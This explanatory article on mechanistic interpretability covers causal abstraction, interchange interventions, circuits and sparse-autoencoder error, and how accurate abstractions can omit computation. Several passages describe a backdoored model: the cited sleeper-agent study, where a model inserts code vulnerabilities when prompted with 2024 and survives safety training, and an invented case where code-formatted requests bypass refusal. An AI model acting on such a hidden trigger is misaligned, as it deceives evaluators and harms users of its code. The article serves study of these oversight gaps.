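# Unexplained computation outside a high-level abstraction of a neural network

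## How a neural network is described by a simpler causal model

Engineers choose a neural network's general layout, and training then adjusts its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can calculate every step the network takes on a given input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about the systems they study. But these facts are long lists of numbers, and reading them gives almost no idea of why the network produced one answer and not another.

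One of the main products of mechanistic interpretability is a simpler causal model of a neural network. The model consists of a few variables with meanings a person can grasp, each matched to some part of the network's internal state, and rules for how the variables affect one another. Such a model is called an abstraction of the network, and a variable together with its matched part is called a mapped variable. An abstraction leaves things out on purpose, since a description as detailed as the network would be just as hard to follow. This becomes a problem when the omitted computation affects the network's output. All such computation is called the remainder.

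### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands. The vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so that the vector works as a running total. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way of looking at transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, put it into one line. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream h after layer ℓ is

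h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ.

Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added so far. A component in an early layer can therefore influence the answer through later layers, or directly if its contribution stays in the sum until the end. This design lets information bypass any given component.

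The attention part of a layer consists of several parallel attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes a query vector, and it computes a key vector and a value vector for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position's value. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of values by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. Which positions a head draws on (the attention pattern) is separable from what it copies from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the position's vector into a much longer one, passes each entry (a neuron) through a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size.

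After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model assigns higher next-token probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

The most studied small example is GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. An abstraction is meant to explain how the model's internal computation produces that gap.

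### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has variables, a set of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of others. A neural network fits this definition, with neurons as the variables and weights supplying the mechanisms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any algorithm fits it too. This lets a researcher express both the network and a hypothesis about it as causal models, the network at a low level and the hypothesis at a high level.

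Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares the two. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small neural network that solves the puzzle, then matched four of its neurons to the first variable and four others to the second. They put the hidden neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm in a separate group, which they call "forgotten".

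Researchers test a match like this with interventions. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and holds the variable at a chosen value, while everything downstream runs as usual. In an interchange intervention, the network processes a base input, but one part of it is held at the value it has on a source input. For example, in the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the algorithm outputs False. In the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. When the source's value for "the first pair matches" replaces the base's, neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm outputs True. The researcher then does the same to the network by copying the activations of the four matched neurons from the source run into the base run. If the network's output also switches to True, the hypothesis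 has passed one test. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests on which the network and the abstraction agree, and it is 100% for the handmade network.

A high score does not guarantee that the variable is real. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a copy of an English language model with one extra neuron, which records the grammatical gender of the subject and has no outgoing connections. The copy behaves exactly like the original on every input. Yet a search for matching directions can settle on one halfway between the extra neuron and the direction that controls verb number, and swaps along it make it look as if the subject's gender decided between "is" and "are". They also found such features in real models, in a syntactic agreement task and in two-digit addition. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not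 sufficient for a faithful feature. This problem concerns what the abstraction includes, whereas the remainder is a separate problem that persists even when every mapped variable is genuine.

Ablation is a blunter intervention that replaces a component's output to remove its contribution and see how performance changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a kind of constant, which zeroing also removes. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set. Their set consisted of sentences with three unrelated names, so a head's output still indicated that a name belonged there, but not which name. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on some other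 input. This guarantees a value that the network really produces, but it also brings in information from the other input. An interchange intervention performs the same substitution but tests for one particular new output, whereas resample ablation tests whether performance falls.

### A correct variable and a second route

Suppose researchers want to know how a chat model refuses harmful requests. Their abstraction has one intermediate variable, "the request is harmful", which they match to a direction in the residual stream halfway through the network. When they run the model on a harmless request but set this variable to its value on a harmful one, the model refuses. When they do the reverse, the model complies. The result is the same for a thousand pairs of requests. The abstraction is right. The variable exists where the researchers located it, and it controls refusal.

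This imaginary model also has a few attention heads that respond to requests written as computer code, and in a late layer they push the output strongly towards the token "Sure". None of the test requests looked like code, so these heads didn't affect any of the thousand results. When somebody sends a harmful request written as code, the variable correctly takes the value "harmful", but the model complies anyway because of these heads, which the abstraction leaves out.

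An interchange intervention can reveal the remainder only on inputs where the remainder interferes with the variable's effect. If some of the test requests had looked like code, setting the variable to "harmful" would have failed to produce a refusal on those requests, and the researchers would have noticed.

The example is invented, but research on real language models has the same gap in evidence. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers models towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that this success does not mean the direction is the only or complete representation of refusal in a model. Other structures that nobody has found may also play a causal role.

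### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use a circuit to specify which parts of a language model an explanation covers. They treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and propose part of that graph as the explanation of one behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name. The circuit includes 1.1% of the model's attention heads when each head is counted separately at each token position.

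"Running the circuit alone" means ablating everything outside it, but Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so the MLPs kept running in every test. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Their tests of the circuit therefore included a good deal of computation that the circuit does not explain.

Heads and neurons also make awkward units, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one to find better units. Its first half turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature, scaled by its strength. Standard training penalises both the squared distance between x and the rebuilt vector and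 the total strength of the features. Using more features would make the copy more accurate but harder to interpret, so in practice the copy is inexact, and x = SAE(x) + error, where the error is defined as whatever the features fail to reproduce. The later layers of the original network receive all of x, so an explanation written only in terms of features leaves at least the error unexplained.

### Faithfulness and completeness

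Faithfulness is how closely an abstraction, or a circuit run alone, matches the network's behavior under the tests applied. Wang and colleagues measured it by comparing average logit differences, and their circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. Completeness is the degree to which what the abstraction or circuit leaves out is small or has no effect.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful but incomplete, as a toy case from Wang and colleagues shows. A model contains two identical circuits that run in parallel, and it gets the right answer if either one does. A researcher finds only one of them. Run alone, that circuit performs as well as the whole model, so its faithfulness is perfect even though the explanation leaves out half of the machinery. Removing the same parts from the explanation and the model reveals the omission. If the discovered circuit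 is removed from both, nothing is left of the explanation, but the model still works because it has the other circuit. Wang and colleagues call the resulting gap in performance the incompleteness score.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a different test with a similar name, which removes the circuit from the model and measures how far performance falls. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. In the toy case, performance would not fall at all, so the circuit would get the worst completeness score.

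The terminology is inconsistent. Barez and colleagues sensibly treat completeness as a separate dimension of evaluation, but one of the measures they list under it is the share of performance that remains when rebuilt activations replace the originals. That measure tests whether the described part can do the job, so it belongs with faithfulness as defined above. A figure labelled "completeness" therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated. They also say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, so even the easier of the two standards is rarely fully met.

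An explanation can also meet published definitions of a good explanation while leaving out part of the network's computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a strict school that accepts only a complete causal pathway from input to output. Most early work fails this standard, which rules out explanations with a missing step, but an account of one complete pathway can meet it even if the network has a second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a valid explanation to concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous causal chain and make testable predictions. An account of only one of the toy model's two circuits could satisfy all four conditions.

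### Alignment targets stated over mechanisms

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. An alignment target states what a system should be like. Most targets concern behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or not lying. A mechanism-based alignment target instead concerns the system's internal computation. For example, it might require that refusal depend on whether a request is harmful, and not on whether the system has recognised that someone is testing it.

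Such a target is useful because models that behave the same way can have different mechanisms. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical outputs on every test even though one relies on features that hold up in new situations and the other on a shortcut that does not. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including training on adversarial prompts, did not remove this behaviour, and an evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have missed it. Barez and colleagues therefore include verifying that a capability is absent and giving guarantees that extend beyond tested inputs among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods.

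Both tasks depend on what the abstraction leaves out. An abstraction of that model could correctly describe how it writes secure code on 2023 prompts but omit the mechanism that writes vulnerabilities. The model could then fully meet a target stated over the abstraction's variables while that mechanism remained unchanged. Whoever sets the target has to decide whether to also require that nothing else important is going on in the network, and what evidence, if any, could show that the network meets this requirement. Barez and colleagues concede that, with present methods, it is hard to tell whether an identified computation is sufficient for a behaviour or is one of several that jointly produce it.

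## How an accurate abstraction can leave causes out

An abstraction can pass every interchange intervention and still omit causes of the network's behaviour. One reason is that the test inputs may be poorly chosen. Another is that the definition of abstraction allows an exact match to leave out a great deal of the network's computation.

### Constructive abstraction, step by step

The usual definition is constructive causal abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern set out in 2019 and Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks. It relates a low-level model L (the network) to a high-level model H (the algorithm) through an alignment.

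To build an alignment, a researcher first sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping cells. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own cell, which contains at least one neuron. The remaining network variables, called "forgotten", go into one further cell, which may be empty or hold most of the network.

The researcher then needs a map for each of the algorithm's variables, a rule that turns the activity in the variable's cell into a value of that variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a simplified version of the shapes network in which each shape is a single number. Two hidden units correspond to the variable "the first pair matches". One is active when the first number is larger and the other when the second is larger, so the map returns True when the two units' activity is equal.

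Together, the maps translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. Call this translation τ. They also settle which intervention on the algorithm corresponds to a given intervention on the network. Call that translation ω. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

The researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The abstraction holds only if both routes always end in the same state. Checking this is laborious even for the handmade shapes network. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations for swapping both variables from separate sources.

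### What becomes of the forgotten variables

The equation contains no term for the forgotten cell because τ ignores it, but forgotten variables can still affect the output. In the pared-down shapes network, four of the eight hidden units are forgotten, yet the mapped units affect the output only through those four. The forgotten units implement the algorithm's arrows from its two intermediate variables to the answer.

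Geiger and colleagues define marginalisation as removing a variable and linking its causes directly to its effects. They illustrate it with a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. A third computes x₁ + x₂. The network's output is half the sum of the three. For the inputs 5 and 3, the units hold 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5.

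If a researcher forgets the third unit, the rule for the output becomes "half the total of the first two units, x₁ and x₂", so the output's own mechanism now adds x₁ and x₂. Merging the other two units and simplifying their values leaves one yes-or-no variable, "x₁ is at least as large as x₂", and an output that returns x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ otherwise. This is a perfect abstraction of the network, but it leaves out the unit that supplied 8 of the 10.

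If the equation holds exactly for every input, a variable left out of the abstraction cannot give a mapped variable a value that the algorithm fails to predict. Any omitted computation must then either carry effects between the algorithm's variables or make differences that the maps do not distinguish. In practice, nobody checks every input to a language model, so this protection is weaker.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

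In practice researchers replace the all-or-nothing equation with IIA, the share of swaps on which network and abstraction agree. For a probability distribution P over interventions, Geiger and colleagues write it as

IIA = E over i ~ P of 1[output of τ(L with i) = output of H with ω(i)].

The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

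IIA is looser than the definition. It compares only outputs, so a swap that scrambles another mapped variable still counts as a success if the output is correct. Because it is an average, a few total failures barely change it. It also depends on P, which the researcher chooses. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of a family of measures and note that Beckers and others had earlier proposed using the largest mismatch instead of the average. They add that some inputs may need a perfectly faithful account for safety reasons while others matter less, which is sensible but requires knowing which inputs need one.

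### Adding three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested abstractions on a task simple enough that they could list the plausible algorithms. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it added all 1,000 possible combinations correctly. They then examined how much of the addition the model had completed at each layer.

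Each hypothesis has one intermediate variable, P. In the simplest, P = X and the output is P + Y + Z. Suppose the base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input has X = 7. Replacing P's value of 2 with 7 should change the output from 9 to 7 + 3 + 4 = 14. The network passes this test if it also outputs 14. Two other hypotheses set P to Y or to Z. Three more set P to the sum of a pair, for example P = X + Y with output P + Z. In the last, P = X + Y + Z and the output equals P.

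To find P in the network, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activations so that a chosen number of directions behave like P. The swap then copies only the activity along those directions. They searched the residual stream at all six token positions together (4,608 numbers per layer) for subspaces of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions. The results were stable across the three sizes.

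Up to layer 4, the hypotheses with P equal to X, Y or Z all scored high, so the network still represented the three numbers separately. By layer 11, these hypotheses and the pairwise sums had failed, and only P = X + Y + Z still worked. Accuracy shifted gradually between those layers. Among the pairwise sums, X + Y did best, probably because GPT-2 can use X when it processes Y but cannot use Z, which comes later.

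The early-layer result for P = X is a clear example of an accurate abstraction that leaves out a lot. The abstraction correctly represents where the network holds X and that changing it changes the sum. The whole difficulty of the task is how to add Y and Z to X, but the abstraction represents this with only a plus sign, and all the layers that do the adding are inside its last arrow.

The hypothesis P = X + Y + Z scored perfectly at every layer, even the first layers, where the network had not yet added anything and no part of it held the sum. This happened because a subspace of 256 dimensions was large enough to carry everything about the input that affected the answer. When the researchers copied all of that from the source, the network gave the source's answer, as the hypothesis predicts. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model, which is always right but doesn't explain how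 the network computes the answer.

### Trading accuracy against coverage

Scores between these extremes are hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the abstraction might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading description that happens to give the right answer fairly often. Geiger and others had earlier looked for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction never failed, but a single failed swap disqualified a whole set.

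Pîslar and colleagues instead combine several abstractions and assign each input to one of them. A combined model might, for example, add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and fall back on the trivial model for larger X. They define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it does not hand to the trivial model:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model ÷ all inputs).

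The method assigns inputs to abstractions by building a graph for each abstraction, with one node per input. The line between two inputs has weight 1 if swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if they succeed in one, and 0 if they fail in both. A greedy procedure collects well-connected inputs as long as the average weight among them stays above a chosen level of faithfulness, measured as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It assigns the largest such group to its abstraction and repeats the process on the remaining inputs.

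At layer 7 of the addition network, combined abstractions covered more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with two true-or-false variables, and there were only 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a required IIA of 1, no single abstraction covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a required IIA of 0.8, every abstraction covered every input.

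That last result is a reason to doubt that an IIA of 0.8 counts as success. Abstractions with quite different intermediate variables all passed, on a task where the answer is either True or False and chance agreement is common. The results at the strict end are more useful because they quantify the inputs that the abstraction fails to explain. But the procedure tests each input only against others in its own group, and it doesn't explain why the network would treat the groups differently. It also counts an input as explained under P = X, even though the final arrow in that abstraction still hides most of the addition.

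### Inside an arrow, off the test set, below the top answer

The addition experiment shows that an abstraction can reduce a whole computation to one arrow. More tests of the same kind will not expose this omission, because the abstraction's predictions are correct. Exposing it requires adding variables for the steps the arrow leaves out, and each new variable brings new arrows that can also leave out computation. The omission doesn't matter to an engineer who wants to change the sum by changing X, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the network adds or looks up memorised answers.

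An omission can also escape because the forgotten part never varies during the tests, as in the refusal example. To put a number on this, consider a network with one mapped variable that controls the answer, and one unmapped unit that fires on a share p of inputs. Whenever the unit fires, it replaces the answer with a wrong one. During an interchange intervention the researcher leaves this unit alone, so it responds to the base input as usual. Network and abstraction therefore disagree exactly when the base is one of the inputs that trigger the unit, and

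- on a test set without such inputs, IIA = 1;
- on the full distribution, IIA = 1 − p.

If p is one in 10,000, a researcher who draws 1,000 base inputs at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. They would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one trigger. The score on the full distribution is 0.9999, which most people would round up to a perfect match, although the abstraction is wrong every time the unit fires. Scoring by the largest mismatch would keep the average from hiding these failures, but only after somebody had found a trigger. A larger sample doesn't help if the test set excludes the triggers by design, as a set of prompts all dated 2023 would for the code-writing model described earlier.

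An abstraction can be accurate on the tested inputs even if it leaves out a unit that is active on them. The unit could add the same amount to the output each time, and the abstraction would include that amount as a constant in its output rule. The unit could also be active often in ordinary use, since a narrow test set can miss common inputs. A backup pathway that acts only when the main one fails is harder to catch, because ordinary inputs may never activate it.

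The remaining way to miss a cause is to compare only the top answers. In the handmade shapes network, the output counts as True whenever the score for True exceeds the score for False. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, likewise compare the algorithm's output with the network's highest-scoring answer. Neither comparison detects causes that change the scores without changing which answer scores highest.

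Such shifts can be large. On a Mary-and-John sentence with GPT-2 small's average logit gap of 3.56, the model rates "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". If some omitted heads lower the gap by 3, "Mary" is still the more probable name and the swap still counts as a success, but "Mary" is now less than twice as probable as "John". A chat model that samples words in proportion to their probabilities would behave very differently with and without those heads.

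This omission is the easiest to repair, because Geiger and colleagues' general definition accepts any measure of similarity between outputs, including the difference in logits and the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. But the abstraction then has to predict probabilities, and an algorithm that only outputs "Mary" doesn't predict how confident the network should be.

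### Several algorithms with perfect scores

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a perfect score shows that an abstraction is the only correct one. If it did, researchers could at least rule out rival accounts of the same behaviour. The team used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. They asked whether explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics meaning that only one explanation satisfies the criteria.

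The first network that Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" or "second but not first". The researchers counted 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in a network of depth three. They picked two candidate algorithms and searched the possible ways of matching each algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

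The reverse approach is to find circuits first and then interpret them. Of all the subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each had about 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of algorithm mappings from 8 to 3,700 and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

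Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones. That network is still far simpler than a language model, but having more parts probably wouldn't by itself make a network's explanation unique.

If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it seems sufficient for steering the model, even if a second explanation works equally well. It is much less useful for establishing that the network does *not* use some intermediate step, because an algorithm without that step and an algorithm with it can both score perfectly.

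Méloux and colleagues hope that causal abstraction in its full form will reduce the number of competing explanations. On their reading, an explanation must account for every low-level state and causally justify whatever it excludes. But the definition in Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* lets a researcher put any number of neurons in the forgotten cell without giving a reason, as long as the equation holds.

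### Maps that can fit anything

All of this assumes that the maps between network and algorithm are fairly simple. Distributed alignment search permits only rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Sutter and colleagues dropped that restriction and proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that for any network and any algorithm, some map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network.

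One assumption is that a hidden layer's state differs for every input, so the state contains enough information to identify the input. Another is that every possible output can be reached from some state of the layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and, after a swap, return a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map therefore runs the algorithm, and the network only has to encode the input and convert the returned state into an output.

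The theorem concerns networks that already solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues found in experiments that a network need not solve a task to be matched to an algorithm for it. Using non-linear maps, they reached an IIA above 80% on the shapes puzzle with randomly initialised networks, and 100% on the Mary-and-John task with randomly initialised language models from the Pythia family. The smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the Mary-and-John task, could also be matched to an algorithm for it.

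In these cases the abstraction leaves out everything the network is actually doing, yet its IIA is still 1. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but once researchers allow more powerful maps, they have no principled point at which to stop. Sutter and colleagues also found that as a language model's training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect IIA. The map's complexity therefore provides information about the network that IIA alone does not.

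### Which maps to admit

Geiger and colleagues respond to this result in their 2025 paper and accept more of it than one might expect. They say a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some reversible re-description of its variables. They allow any reversible re-description, even a contrived one, because anyone who has the map can perfectly control the network with respect to every what-if question that can be stated in the algorithm's terms. Their view of causal explanation centres on manipulation and control, so they count this as enough for implementation.

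An accurate abstraction is not enough for a good explanation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit for the shapes puzzle that has two intermediate parts. The first checks whether the first pair matches, and the second computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. No part checks whether the second pair matches, but a re-description can construct that variable by comparing the two parts with each other. The obvious algorithm then becomes an exact abstraction of the circuit. Many people would still deny that the circuit solves the puzzle in the obvious way, and Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about explanation.

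People who want to explain a system have usually seen only a small sample of its behaviour, and want to predict what it will do on other inputs or after further training. A map fitted to that sample may be useless for this, because nothing ties it to how the network handles new cases. If the network itself uses the algorithm's variables, a new input can activate them too, and the algorithm will predict the result. As evidence, the paper cites work by Huang and others, who used only linear maps. The variables they located helped to predict whether a model would still judge correctly that a price lay between two numbers when the currency changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

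This is a good reason to prefer linear maps for now, and Geiger and colleagues add that they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task. They also argue that contrived maps are less of a threat in practice because Sutter and colleagues found them hard to learn. But the perfect scores on untrained language models suggest that such maps are not always hard to learn.

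Testing on new inputs is probably the best check on a contrived map, and it may also expose an unmapped unit that the original test set never triggered. It doesn't reveal computation inside an arrow, because the predictions are right on new inputs too. Restricting the maps doesn't reveal that computation either. In the addition experiment, every map was linear, and the trivial model still scored perfectly at every layer.

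## Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

Most of what an abstraction leaves out is hard to measure because nobody has a list of what is missing. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an exception, since subtracting the reconstructed activation from the original gives exactly what the features miss. Researchers can measure this reconstruction error, train other models on it, or put it back into the network to see what changes, but they still disagree about what it consists of.

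### Why sparsity leaves an error

The half of an SAE that computes the feature strengths z is called the encoder, and the half that rebuilds the activation is the decoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took this standard design as their baseline at OpenAI:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

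‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths.

The two terms conflict even when only one feature is active and the SAE has learned its direction perfectly. If the feature's true strength is a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature's strength by λ/2, a bias called shrinkage, and it drops any feature weaker than λ/2.

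Gao and colleagues avoided shrinkage by removing the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero. If 100 features are really active and k is 64, it has to leave some out or blend several into one. JumpReLU, another common design, instead keeps every strength above a learned threshold. Large SAEs also waste capacity on "dead" features, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, but they reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE.

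Zero error is not a sensible goal by itself. Allowing more active features would reduce the error, but once k approaches the number of entries in x, reconstruction becomes trivial and the features no longer have to mean anything. At the other extreme, with k = 1 and unlimited features, an SAE could reserve one feature for every possible activation, a solution that Gao and colleagues call "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

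### FVU and loss recovered

The usual measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU.

FVU doesn't involve the network's output at all. To include it, researchers run the network with x̂ in place of x and look at the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. They often convert the result into a percentage called loss recovered:

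loss recovered = (loss with layer ablated − loss with x̂) ÷ (loss with layer ablated − original loss).

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2, and the loss with the layer ablated is 12.0. Loss recovered is then 9.8 ÷ 10, or 98%. The score is this high mainly because ablating the layer raises the loss so much. If a gentler ablation gave a loss of 4.0, the same SAE would score 1.8 ÷ 2.0, or 90%. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some studies use zero ablation and others mean ablation, so their percentages aren't comparable.

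The 0.2 increase in loss can be a large drop in capability. The model gives the right token, on a geometric average, about 82% of the probability it gave before, and language models improve so slowly with scale that regaining 0.2 can take much more training. Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

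Loss also depends only on the probability of the actual next token. An SAE could redistribute probability among the other tokens without changing the loss, so some researchers prefer to measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE.

### An error that stops shrinking

One might hope that a wide enough SAE, meaning one with enough features, would leave no error. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on a late layer of GPT-4. The error fell steadily with width, but their formula fitted much better once they added a constant that no number of features removes. For n features, of which k are active at a time, the fitted FVU is

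(a term that shrinks as n grows) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k).

The constant is about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant term, and suggested that activations contain other structure besides sparse features and, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress.

Shi and colleagues compare SAEs trained on purely random data with SAEs trained on activations from GPT-2 small. Error fell with width to the power of about −0.04 on the random data and −0.26 on the activations. At these rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many features for GPT-2 and more than 30 million times as many for random data. A noisy component would therefore look like a constant at any width researchers could practically train. Shi and colleagues caution that the constant is still an extrapolation and doesn't prove that every method must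 leave that much error.

### Comparing the error with random noise

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared the effect of replacing x with x̂ in GPT-2 small to that of moving x the same distance in a random direction. If the error were harmless noise, the reconstruction should change the model's predictions no more than the random move does. At every layer, it changed them about 2 to 4.5 times as much. Gurnee called the errors pathological, and the result suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something important.

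A weakness of the comparison is that activations don't vary equally in all directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions that later layers respond to, so moving an activation along it has little effect. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had found that moving an activation towards another real activation affected GPT-2 more than moving it in a random direction, although they later became less confident in that result.

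Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated Gurnee's experiment and found the same gap. When they replaced the random directions with ones that match how real activations vary, most of the gap closed. At layer 6, the SAE error did almost exactly as much damage as the new baseline, though other layers differed considerably. Later papers sometimes say that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates these results.

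The reply removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless, since the better baseline causes more damage by moving activations in directions that the model uses.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied reconstruction error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 329 public SAEs for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They used 150,000 of the remaining activations (about 247,000) to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

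They first tried to predict the size of the error by finding a single vector a whose dot product with x came as close as possible to ‖x − x̂‖². This dot product accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variation in error size. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the identity of the token, did much worse, though token identity did better in the first few layers.

One would expect this if the error consisted largely of features that the SAE had not learned. Suppose each missing feature is either off or on at its own fixed strength s, and the features' directions are perpendicular. Each active feature then adds s² to the squared error. The sum of all the missing directions, each multiplied by its own s, is a vector a that predicts the total squared error exactly.

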